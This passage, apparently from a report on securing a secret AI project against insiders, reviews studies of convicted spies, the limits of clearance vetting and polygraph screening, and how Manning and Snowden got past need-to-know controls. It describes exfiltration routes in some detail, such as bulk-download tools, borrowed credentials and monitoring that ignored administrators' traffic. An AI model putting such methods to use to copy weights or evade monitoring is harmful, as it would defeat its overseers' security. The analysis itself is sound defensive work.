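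Only nine of the 83 appear to have sought or kept a job in order to take material. The researchers found no evidence of such a plan in the other 74 cases. The number of planted agents may be even lower than nine, since the researchers' example of this behaviour is someone who turns down promotions to keep access to secrets, and that person may have formed the plan after joining. However, public sources are incomplete, and a few of the 74 may have hidden their intentions well. The gap between nine and 74 is so large that these errors are unlikely to change the main result, which is that most offenders turned against their employer after joining.

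The researchers also broke the 13 guidelines down into 75 disqualifying factors and compared these with each person's behaviour before arrest. All 83 people matched the guideline on handling protected information, and 82 matched the one on personal conduct. However, the most common matches were for factors that mostly described the crime itself, such as breaking the rules on protected information (81 people) and violating a written commitment to the employer (80). An investigator probably could not have seen such behaviour until the material was gone.

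Other guidelines matched far fewer people:

| Guideline | Offenders who matched it, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Criminal conduct | 25 |
| Finances | 21 |
| Psychological conditions | 18 |
| Alcohol | 12 |
| Drugs | 12 |

The researchers counted everything up to the arrest, so some of this behaviour may have started after the thefts began. They also had no comparison group of honest employees, so the numbers do not show whether these problems were more common among offenders than among other clearance holders.

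The same difficulty affects foreign ties, which were more common. Of the 83, 44 had a relative, friend or other contact abroad who might have exposed them to pressure. AI laboratories employ many foreign-born researchers, so screening for such ties would flag a large share of their honest staff.

Money was the most common motive, playing a part for 40 of the 83. Yet only nine people had shown they were unable or unwilling to pay their debts, and only eight had unexplained wealth. Jaros and colleagues conclude that the financial motive generally came from greed. A credit check can find debt, but it can't reveal greed until someone starts spending the proceeds.

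### Clearances and motives since 1947

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a larger PERSEREC study covering a longer period, examines 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences and groups them by when they began. It includes some people who were never convicted, such as those who defected or died first. Like the study by Jaros and colleagues, it relies mainly on public sources, and some cases appear in both, so the two studies are not independent.

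| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement was the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

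Much of the rise in offenders without a clearance reflects which cases the study counts. The latest group includes more people who broke export laws, stole trade secrets or acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government. According to Herbig's case list, 29 people in this group held no clearance, and 16 of them passed on information that wasn't classified. The rise is therefore weak evidence that clearances keep the wrong people out and force spies to work from the outside, or that uncleared people often get hold of secrets.

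The rest of those 29 are more relevant to a secret AI project. Five worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information or remembered some. Another six used secrets they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. Vetting current staff does little to stop a former employee or an employee's spouse. Former staff are a greater danger to algorithmic insights than to the weights, because nobody can memorise the weights.

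Herbig also found that after 1990, divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause before the United States, were almost as common a motive as money. Most people in the latest group received no payment, although some had hoped for one and were intercepted before they could hand anything over. Motives are hard to establish, and Herbig acknowledges that ranking them involves subjective judgement. Still, a vetting system that concentrates on financial trouble would miss a large share of these people.

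### Planted agents and employees who change

Vetting has two purposes and does not serve them equally well. One is to keep out people who already intend to steal. Signs of that intent exist at the time of the investigation, so a background check has a reasonable chance of finding them. Checks have still missed some of these people. Herbig describes three whom Cuban intelligence recruited before they took the government jobs in which they spied.

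Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She recruited a friend, Ana Montes. In 1985 the two travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice for polygraph examinations. Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, became its leading expert on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for about 17 years. Velazquez worked at several government agencies and later moved to Sweden, out of reach of American prosecutors.

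The third, Walter Kendall Myers, looked for a government job because a Cuban officer had told him to. He joined the State Department and eventually received a Top Secret clearance, although he had travelled illegally to Cuba and grown marijuana at home. Either fact would have concerned an adjudicator who knew about it.

Screening has also had successes. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver to apply to the CIA, but he never got the job and, according to Herbig, was sentenced to four years in prison. Nobody outside the government knows how many similar applicants investigators have turned away. A competent intelligence service will also try to choose people with clean records. Screening probably makes a planted agent more expensive and slower to place, but a state that badly wanted the weights could try several candidates and would need only one to succeed.

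The initial investigation is also meant to predict who will change later, but it is weak at this because in most cases there is nothing to find yet. Half of the people in Herbig's latest group were 40 or older when they began spying, often far into a career. Jack Teixeira was in his early twenties, but he too had passed the investigation for a Top Secret clearance before he began sharing documents.

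Continuous vetting is a sensible response because it looks for changes after a clearance is granted. It works best for problems that produce records, such as arrests or bankruptcies. Many of the events that preceded thefts in the study by Jaros and colleagues left no such records. For 20 of the 83 people, a setback at work, such as a demotion or a refused request for leave, contributed to the decision to steal. Courts and credit agencies have no record of such setbacks, but the person's manager knows about them. Friends, family and colleagues could also see things that automated checks could not. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it.

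Timing is also a problem for continuous vetting when a single theft is enough to do the damage. An employee who decides on Monday to copy the weights on Friday will probably leave no trace before Friday in the databases that vetting checks.

### The people screening keeps out

Defenders of the clearance system can fairly reply that studies of convicted spies include almost nobody whom screening stopped. The studies leave out applicants whom adjudicators refused, people who lost their clearances before they did any harm, and those who never applied because they expected to fail. Even if vetting removed nine out of ten potential spies, most of the people in these studies would still have passed it.

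The small number of known cases fits this argument. Jaros and colleagues counted 83 convictions over about 32 years, or fewer than three a year. In 2022 the national security workforce included roughly 5 million people from the Defense Department and its contractors. Even if the true number of offenders is several times higher, very few people with access steal secrets. That might be because vetting works, or because hardly anyone would steal secrets even without it. Testing this would require a similar group of people who had access without vetting, and no government has an incentive to create one.

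Denial rates are the closest thing to direct evidence, but the data are patchy. In the 2021 financial year, DCSA's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, which Jones calculates as 0.22 percent. That rate understates how selective the system is towards new applicants, because the total includes other kinds of vetting and checks on people already in their jobs. Between 2016 and 2019, the Defense Department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year, according to ClearanceJobs (2021).

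Some intelligence agencies reject far more people. In 2015, the last year for which the government published rates by agency, the CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial cases, the National Security Agency 6.1 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent. FAS reported that the National Security Agency's rate was 9.2 percent in 2014. These differences partly reflect how agencies count, because the FBI may drop applicants during an earlier suitability review and does not record these as denials. An AI project that screened 1,000 people might therefore refuse from a handful to nearly a hundred, depending on whose standards it adopted.

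It is unclear how many of those people would have stolen anything. Financial problems featured in 378 of the 486 denials reported in the 2017 letter to Congress. Defenders could argue that few convicted spies had serious debts because the system had already refused the people who did. Critics could argue that the system mostly rejects people with money troubles who would never have betrayed anyone. Both explanations fit the data, and both may be partly right.

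There is evidence that vetting discourages applicants in general, but not that it discourages dangerous ones. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process. An AI project would lose some good researchers this way. An applicant working for a foreign intelligence service has more reason than most to put up with the forms and the wait.

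## Polygraph examinations

Background checks and continuous vetting rely on records and on what other people have noticed. A polygraph examination is meant to uncover things someone has told nobody. Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, use it on applicants and existing staff. If it worked reliably, it would fill a large gap in vetting, because most offenders decide to steal after they are hired and many leave no record of the decision.

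### How an examiner reaches a result

A polygraph uses sensors worn by the examinee to record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. The examinee answers yes-or-no questions, and the examiner looks for unusually strong responses. The polygraph does not measure lying directly. According to the US National Research Council's 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, practitioners believe that lying causes a reaction, such as fear of detection, that appears in the recordings.

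Some people are nervous throughout, so the examiner needs a baseline for the important answers. The oldest method uses neutral questions, such as whether today is Monday. Another uses questions that make almost anyone uncomfortable, such as whether they have ever stolen something small from work. In theory, an honest employee worries more about the theft question than about one on espionage, and a spy does the opposite. If the espionage question produces the stronger response, the examiner suspects deception.

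A third method, the concealed information test, works only when investigators know about a specific event. If they know that a burglar came in through the bathroom window, for example, they can list five possible entrances and see whether a suspect who denies all knowledge of the burglary reacts most strongly to the right one. Agencies can't use this method for routine screening, because there is no event to ask about.

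The examination is also an interrogation. Beforehand, the examiner goes through the questions and may try to convince the examinee that the machine will detect any lie, sometimes with a demonstration that involves a trick. When a response looks suspicious, the examiner asks for an explanation, clears up any misunderstanding and often repeats the questions. The result therefore depends partly on whether the examiner believes the explanation.

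Screening questions are harder to answer truthfully than questions about a known event. An employee knows whether they took a particular file home yesterday, but if asked whether they have ever revealed classified information, they may remember a vague remark to their spouse and not know whether it counts. Honest people can therefore feel that they are lying, and two people who have done the same trivial thing may react very differently.

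### Evidence on accuracy

The National Research Council committee measured accuracy using 57 studies, which together covered about 3,700 examinations. Fifty were laboratory studies, and their volunteers were mostly students, military trainees and other convenient recruits. Typically, some of the volunteers committed a mock crime and then lied about it. The other seven studies used police or examiners' files from real investigations and compared the charts with confessions or other strong evidence.

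The committee scored each set of results on an accuracy index that runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect test. The index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen honest person. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. The percentage of correct results can differ from these figures because it also depends on how many examinees are lying and how strictly the examiner reads the charts. In studies where about 10 percent of honest people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

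The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least for people not trained to beat them. It thought these results overstated real-world accuracy. Laboratory tests take place under controlled conditions. Field studies mostly include cases where the truth came out, and a failed test may have led to the confession that researchers then used to confirm the test result.

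The committee found no convincing theory or evidence that laboratory studies understate the polygraph's accuracy. Practitioners argue that they do, because a real spy has far more to fear than a student volunteer. But an innocent employee whose career is at stake also has a lot to fear, and may react as a liar would.

There is even less evidence about screening. Only four of the 57 studies simulated it, and the committee found just one field study, a flawed one, that bore directly on the accuracy of testing job applicants. The committee judged that screening was almost certainly less accurate than testing about a specific incident. In 2019, the psychologists Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer research on comparison questions and found that its quality had barely improved and that the committee's main conclusions still stood.

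### Why most people who fail are innocent

Even a fairly accurate test works badly when almost nobody is guilty. The committee illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected from real screening. The National Research Council gives the results for two settings of the test:

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
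|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, the agency must investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the second, it must investigate only 41, but eight of the ten spies pass. An agency can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold for failure, but reducing both requires a more accurate test.

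Suppose an AI laboratory has 500 staff, one of whom plans to steal the weights, and a polygraph test that catches 80 percent of such insiders and wrongly flags 16 percent of everyone else, about the same as the first setting in the table. The test would flag about 80 of the 499 honest employees, and the insider would have a one-in-five chance of passing. On average, about one in a hundred of the people who fail would be guilty. This is a best case because it relies on the committee's generous assumption about accuracy.

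The reason is the base rate, which is the share of people tested who are guilty. An insider has an 80 percent chance of failing and an honest colleague has a 16 percent chance, so a failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by five. In this laboratory, the odds rise from 1 to 499 to 5 to 499, which is still only about one chance in a hundred. If the police gave the same test to a group of suspects, half of whom were guilty, the odds would rise from even to 5 to 1, and 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but a much smaller share of the police suspects are innocent people it could flag by mistake.

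A rate of one insider in 500 may be too pessimistic. Wartime Los Alamos had four known spies among roughly 6,000 staff, or one in 1,500. At that rate, only about one in 300 of those who failed the polygraph would be guilty. Passing also provides little information, because most employees are honest to begin with. In the laboratory of 500, it lowers an employee's chance of being the insider from one in 500 to about one in 2,100.

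Requiring stronger signs of deception before failing someone would spare most of the honest staff. With the second setting in the table, about two honest people out of 499 would fail, but the insider would pass four times out of five. The National Research Council committee noted that the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported very few failures. It concluded that screening that fails so few people must miss most of those who lie.

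When a single theft is irreversible, investigating 80 innocent people would be reasonable if the investigations could reliably identify the guilty person. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests because they have a better test for anyone who tests positive, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Repeating the examination would probably help less than it seems, since a person who reacts strongly out of anxiety may well do so again. The committee therefore advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for dismissal. Even that would burden an AI project, which would have to watch or reassign 80 researchers during the investigations.

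### Ames, Montes, Hanssen and Shriver

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He exposed many of the CIA's and FBI's Soviet sources, and the Soviets executed several of them. He took two polygraph examinations while he was spying and passed both.

The first was on 2 May 1986. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had "pitched" him, meaning tried to recruit him. He explained that his job involved pitching to other people, that a recent defector might have made him known to the Soviets, and that he was worried about someone approaching him in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and judged him truthful, and the examiner's supervisors agreed.

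When the FBI reexamined Ames's polygraph charts in June 1993, it concluded that nobody had resolved his reaction to the recruitment question. It also saw significant signs of deception in his answers about disclosing classified material. This suggests that the instrument detected something and the examiner persuaded himself to dismiss it. But Ames was already a suspect by 1993, and it is easier to find deception in a chart when you expect it.

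The CIA tested Ames again in 1991, when it had much better reasons to suspect him. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house, and a thorough background investigation had raised further questions about his spending. According to the CIA Inspector General, nobody passed this information to the examiners, who gave him a standard test. Both examiners later said the information could have significantly changed their approach. The Inspector General called the 1986 examination deficient, but put most of the blame on the failure to share information and less on the technique. Many examiners also felt that managers, who were behind schedule on retesting staff, valued quantity over quality.

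Five months after passing the polygraph, Ames became head of a CIA group that worked on the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Investigators identified him later, partly by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official.

While searching for the spy in 1988, the CIA followed a false lead to one of Ames's colleagues, who had a history of difficulty with polygraph examinations and, according to a tip, was spending too much money. The money turned out to be from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and significantly diverted the only investigator assigned to the lost sources, while Ames continued to spy. An AI project that failed 80 people on the polygraph at once would need far more than one investigator.

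Ana Montes, the Cuban agent at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had practised for polygraph examinations in Cuba before she joined the agency. Her lawyer said that she passed at least one while working there (Johnson 2002, *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once*). She kept her job until the FBI, which had identified her by other means, arrested her in 2001.

Nobody can tell whether spies trained to beat the polygraph passed because of the training, since untrained spies also pass. The National Research Council committee found that people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records, and that some methods of doing so have worked in the laboratory. It did not know whether these methods would fool an examiner trained to look for them. If they do, the test is weakest against agents planted by a foreign service, who have the most reason to practise and the best teachers.

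The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which covered the Montes case, recommended that agencies keep the charts from counterintelligence polygraph examinations for at least 35 years. The recommendation makes sense given the Ames case, in which investigators learned more from a second look at an old chart than from the original result. Keeping the charts would mainly help to catch long-serving spies.

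The FBI never gave its agent Robert Hanssen a polygraph examination in his 25-year career. He spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, until material from a Russian source led the FBI to him in 2001. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that by then he had given away thousands of pages of classified documents and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. Supporters of the polygraph can fairly argue that regular tests might have caught or deterred him, but he would more likely have passed a test set to fail hardly anyone.

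The case of Glenn Shriver, whom Chinese intelligence paid to apply to the CIA, comes closest to a polygraph success. He withdrew in 2010 during the CIA's screening, which included a polygraph examination, interviews and background checks, so it's hard to tell how much the polygraph contributed. Like a background check, it had a chance of detecting him because he already had something to hide.

Like the studies of convicted spies, these cases can't provide a detection rate, because applicants whom screening stopped rarely appear in public records.

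### Admissions and deterrence

Most of the case for keeping the polygraph would hold even if it could not detect lies, because people who believe it works may admit to things during the examination or decide not to risk spying. The National Research Council committee thought both effects were plausible and that screening probably had some use for these purposes.

Admissions during a polygraph examination can identify an unsuitable employee, but sometimes only after he has learned secrets, as happened with Edward Lee Howard. The CIA hired Howard in 1981 and told him about its operations in the Soviet Union to prepare him for a post in Moscow. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination, and the CIA abruptly dismissed him. He became increasingly bitter and is believed to have met the KGB in January 1985 to give away what he knew. A dismissed AI researcher would likewise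 remember the algorithmic insights learned on the job.

Ames told investigators that he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known that he would face a polygraph examination the following year. He had not taken one since 1976. His statement supports regular testing as a deterrent, but it is a convicted spy's account of his own decision in hindsight. Ames was also "very anxious and tremendously worried" before the 1986 test, yet he continued spying after he passed it.

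Agencies can describe many cases in which people confessed, but the committee found no direct scientific evidence on how useful the polygraph is for eliciting confessions. In particular, it found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy machine they believe is real. The agencies also did not collect data that could be used to measure the accuracy of their screening programmes.

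The committee found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph improves the predictions that other methods already make. An AI project would carry out background investigations anyway, so it needs to know what the polygraph would add. The extra benefit is small if most of the people who make serious admissions would have failed the background check, but it could be large if many of them had clean records.

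The polygraph deters people only if they believe in it, but security officials who believe in it too may relax other precautions for staff who have passed. The committee worried more about overconfident officials than about examinees who doubted the test. It also warned that the prospect of false accusations could drive away people with rare skills, in addition to the candidates whom vetting already puts off.

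### Screening and leak inquiries since the study

After the study, the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, adopted a 2006 rule under which it stopped testing most employees unless it had a specific reason. The number of people covered fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The department's scientists are probably the closest existing match for the staff of a secret AI project, so its decision is a useful precedent for testing only the few people who can reach the most sensitive material.

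The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 sharply limited private employers' use of the polygraph, largely because of doubts about its accuracy in screening, but it does not apply to the government's testing of its own employees. Moving AI development into a government programme would therefore make polygraph screening much easier, though the evidence suggests this is one of the less valuable powers the government could bring.

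In recent years, agencies have also used the polygraph to look for people who talk to journalists. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI tested employees in leak inquiries in 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Defense Department tested several dozen people, including senior commanders, after the press published classified details of American weapons stockpiles. Officials told CBS that such tests are often routine for people at this level, but testing so many at once was extremely rare. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the headquarters that supports the country's most senior military officers, were tested. The Joint Staff has 1,500 to 2,000 members, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026).

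CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports, citing two sources, that nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. This is surprising because, with the more sensitive setting in the National Research Council's table, about eight of 50 honest people would have failed. Perhaps the examiners used a much more lenient standard or, as with Ames in 1986, accepted people's explanations for suspicious responses. With the lenient setting, a leaker in the group would have had about an 80 percent chance of passing, so the result is weak evidence that the leaker was not among them.

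The inquiry may still have frightened other officials into silence. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, sees it as a sign of how far the department will go to stop disclosures. But news that everyone passed could make people fear the polygraph less. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, considers such tests more theatre than fact and is wary of the certainty they can seem to offer.

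A leak inquiry is still a better use of the polygraph than routine screening, because investigators can ask about a particular event and few people had access to the information. The same would be true after a theft of model weights. If one of 20 people with access made the copy, failing a test of the same accuracy as before would raise a suspect's probability of guilt from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Investigators could also use a concealed information test if they kept the details of the theft secret. They would be much more likely to find the thief than in routine screening, but someone else would probably already have the weights.

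## Need-to-know rules and the Manning and Snowden leaks

Vetting and polygraph tests help an agency decide whom to trust. Need-to-know rules limit what trusted people can see, so that someone who passes every test and later turns against the agency can take only some of its secrets. When secrets were on paper, a file room clerk could ask why an analyst wanted a folder. On a computer network, access depends on software permissions, and one badly set permission can expose hundreds of thousands of documents. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, and Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), both held Top Secret clearances and copied far more than their jobs required.

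### How a network applies need-to-know

Each user of a classified network logs in to a personal account. Administrators give the account one or more roles, such as analyst or budget officer, and each role allows access to certain folders and databases. To open a file about a compartmented programme, an account must also be on that programme's list. The system logs who opened, copied or changed a file, so that security staff can look for misuse.

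Software can check whether an account may open a file, but not why the user wants it. If the analyst role gives access to every report from a war, an analyst who needs ten can open all of them. Narrower permissions would follow the need-to-know rule more closely, but someone would have to keep changing them as people's tasks changed, and analysts often can't tell in advance which reports will matter.

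Systems administrators are harder to restrict. They install software, repair accounts, make backups and move files between servers, and some of them control the permissions and the logs. The government calls this privileged access. An administrator may not need to know what a file contains but still controls the machine that stores it. Encryption helps because an administrator can move an encrypted file without being able to read it, but the people who manage the encryption keys then hold the sensitive job.

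### Wider sharing after 2001

Under need-to-know rules, people may never see information that they did not know to ask for. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this problem obvious. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to pool what they knew, and in 2004 it urged them to share much more. Officials described the change as a move from "need to know" to "need to share". *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), a Department of Defense Inspector General audit carried out after Snowden's leak, includes a reply in which the NSA lists this change among the policies that had "completely changed" how its computer systems had to work.

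Much of the sharing took place on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified up to Secret. The military kept databases of field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan there, and the State Department used it to share diplomatic cables, the messages between its embassies and Washington. A separate network, JWICS, connects the intelligence agencies at the TS/SCI level.

Sharing was useful because a patrol's report of a roadside bomb could help the next unit on that road, and nobody at headquarters could know which unit that would be. But each additional reader was another person who could copy the database. Oppenheimer accepted a similar risk at Los Alamos when he let his scientists talk freely. Fuchs could pass on only what he had learned or written down, though, while a user of a shared database can copy all of it without reading it.

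### What Manning could see and what she took

Manning, whom the army then knew as Bradley, enlisted in 2007 and trained as an intelligence analyst. The army taught her the rules thoroughly, according to FindLaw's *United States v. Manning*, the opinion of the army court that later heard her appeal. She took lessons on why governments classify information, signed two nondisclosure agreements, and made a slide show advising soldiers not to post sensitive information on the internet. To get access to the SIPRNet, she promised to use it only for authorised purposes and not to install unauthorised software. The U.S. Army policy she accepted also warned users that the army might monitor their activity.

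In October 2009 Manning deployed to a base east of Baghdad. Although she was a junior soldier, she could open field reports from both wars, assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay and diplomatic cables from around the world. *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) is a transcript of the statement she read at a pre-trial hearing. She said that she had "unlimited access" to the two war databases, which thousands of people used, and that an analyst's job was to look "anywhere and everywhere" for information.

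According to the same statement, she first copied the field reports as a backup because the network was slow and the laptops kept crashing. She said copying each database took about a week and that she left the labelled discs in the open. This is a defendant's account of her own conduct, but it is plausible. If it is accurate, her colleagues had little reason to find the copying suspicious.

In January 2010, while on leave in Maryland, Manning sent the field reports to WikiLeaks, a website that solicited and published secret documents. Over the next few months she sent it about 700 detainee assessments, a batch of diplomatic cables and a video of an American helicopter attack in Iraq. Forensic evidence indicated that she had downloaded about 250,000 cables, using a free program that collects files in bulk. Herbig puts the total at more than 700,000 documents but counts only 150,000 cables,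 so these figures are approximate.

Without such a program, she could have taken far fewer cables. Opening one every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day, she would have needed almost six months to get through 250,000. A daily limit on how many cables an account could open would therefore have made a large difference, and it probably would not have hindered an analyst in Baghdad who legitimately needed a few.

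The way Manning collected the cables also mattered in her appeal. It is a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a government computer and pass on the secrets obtained. Manning argued that she had a right to open the cables and that only a technical barrier could limit her access. The judges disagreed in their opinion, available on FindLaw, holding that written rules can also limit access and that she had broken those rules by using the bulk-download program. They added that the case would have raised a different issue if she had clicked through to each of the 75 or so cables she admitted sending.

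Before she installed that program, Manning had searched the State Department's database for a single cable from the American embassy in Reykjavik, about a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, and sent it to WikiLeaks. An analyst working on security around Baghdad had no obvious need to read it, but nothing on the network stopped her, because her account's permissions did not enforce the need-to-know rule that formally applied to the cables.

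### Warning signs and a chat partner's report

Manning's superiors had reasons to worry. Herbig describes mood swings, outbursts of anger, and threats of violence towards herself and others. Manning complained that she had nobody to talk to about her struggles with her sexuality and gender, which military policy at the time discouraged soldiers from discussing. Officers responded to individual incidents but missed the larger pattern. Despite doubts about sending her to Iraq, they did so because they badly needed capable analysts. Supervision in the secure office there was lax, and nobody stopped her from installing forbidden software or copying whole archives.

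On 20 May 2010, Manning began an online conversation with Adrian Lamo, a hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to the authorities five days later, and the army detained her before the end of the month. The army already knew that someone had leaked the helicopter video, because WikiLeaks had published it in early April, but nothing in the court's account suggests that investigators had identified her before Lamo came forward.

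The U.S. Army (2011) charged Manning, among other offences, with knowingly giving intelligence to the enemy "through indirect means". In 2013 a military judge acquitted her of that charge, the most serious one, but convicted her of most of the others, including six counts under the Espionage Act. The judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May.

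### How Snowden kept his clearance

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) is the fullest official account of how Snowden obtained his access, but parts of it call for caution. To avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Much of the published text is blacked out. The summary states flatly that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, while a footnote acknowledges that one of his associates claimed to have seen records showing that he did. The account is more reliable on the NSA's security failures, since much of that information came from the NSA, which had little reason to exaggerate them.

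Snowden got his Top Secret clearance in 2005 for a job at a University of Maryland research centre. Investigators found only one negative item, a person who did not recommend him for access. He also passed a polygraph. He soon moved to the CIA, first as a contractor and then as an employee who maintained communications systems. Over about seven months of his first overseas posting, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour.

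In 2009 Snowden applied to a company that ran computers for the NSA. The NSA looked him up in a database of clearances that the intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him, and approved him a week later. About three weeks after that check, an entry that is redacted in the published text was added to his record, but the system did not alert the NSA. In 2010 the CIA refused to give Snowden access to its information because of information in the database. He nevertheless returned to NSA work early in 2012. The committee could not establish whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known.

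A routine reinvestigation of Snowden in 2011 was a chance to find these problems. According to a later government review, the investigators never verified his CIA employment or spoke to his CIA supervisors. The only character references they used were the two people he had named, his mother and his girlfriend. Early in 2012 he took another polygraph test, which was inconclusive, and then passed a second. He only began copying documents in bulk several months later, so he may have had nothing to hide when he took the tests.

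### What an administrator could reach

In spring 2012 Snowden moved to an NSA site in Hawaii as a systems administrator for Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers. In June he argued by email with an NSA manager about a software update that had crashed several servers, and received a reprimand for involving a senior official. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began downloading documents in bulk on 12 July.

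None of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He used download tools that the NSA kept on its network for administrators, and collected whatever they found on internal web pages. He also used his privileged access to search other employees' personal network drives. The committee says that when his permissions were not enough, he misled several co-workers to get their login credentials, and that one of them later lost a clearance and resigned. In 2014, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking his colleagues.

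If the committee is right about the credentials, some of the network's restrictions worked as intended, keeping Snowden out of certain files until a colleague gave him access. Better permissions alone can't fix this weakness, because coworkers tend to trust one another, especially when the request comes from the person who repairs their computers.

The NSA monitored traffic on its network, but Snowden's copying did not trigger an alert because moving large amounts of data was part of his job. Another administrator noticed that his personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. In the published account, this was the closest anyone came to discovering him.

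In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The new job gave him access to more documents, but he couldn't get them out from his new workstation. So he went back after hours to his old desk, in a building 20 minutes' drive away, where he had no work reason to be. Cancelling his access to the old workstation when he changed jobs would have been a simple way to apply the need-to-know rule.

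Snowden contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the filmmaker Laura Poitras a month later. In May 2013 he asked for two weeks of medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day Greenwald's first article appeared. Four days later, almost 11 months after his first bulk download, Snowden publicly identified himself as the source. He then flew to Moscow, where Russia granted him asylum, and he has never stood trial.

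The committee concluded that a few fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the number of documents Snowden could remove, or stopped him entirely. The NSA could have set up automatic detection of the misuse of bulk-download tools, disabled removable media for staff who didn't need it for their work, and required two people for any transfer of data to such media. These measures would have limited what Snowden could do even if everyone had still trusted him.

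### The disputed number of documents

The House Intelligence Committee says Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, not counting another 374,000 blank ones. Herbig estimates 1.7 million. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the committee's figure, or fewer than 1,500 documents.

Investigators reached the larger document totals by reconstructing what Snowden did, partly through inference. Intelligence officials included one group of documents because he would have collected them while gathering the ones that reached the press. Nobody has shown publicly how many documents he took out of the building or gave to anyone else. Three years after the leak, the government was still unsure exactly what it had lost.

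The number of files would matter much less in a leak of model weights. A laboratory might never learn which research notes an employee had read, but it would only need to know whether a complete copy of the weights had left. Investigators could determine that only if the logs covered administrators as well as researchers and no administrator could alter them.

### How they explained themselves

Manning (2013), in *The Right to Know*, argued that "this type of information should become public". She had told Lamo that she could have sold the cables to Russia or China, but that they belonged in the public domain. In court she played down the sensitivity of the field reports, saying that most of the events in them were already public and that the reports normally stopped being sensitive within 48 to 72 hours.

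The judges on Manning's appeal took a more serious view, noting that the material available to her included military tactics and the names of people secretly cooperating with the allies. She had assured WikiLeaks in a note that the field reports contained nothing that would identify sources. Herbig considers her aims grandiose and argues that she had no specific government misconduct in mind. That argument seems too sweeping for the helicopter video, which showed a 2007 attack that killed two Reuters journalists and about 12 Iraqi civilians.

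WikiLeaks at first worked with newspapers to remove names and other dangerous details before publication. After a password leaked, WikiLeaks released most of the remaining documents unredacted. Manning had suggested that WikiLeaks might wait three to six months to work out how best to release the field reports and protect their source. But once she had sent her files, she could no longer control what happened to them.

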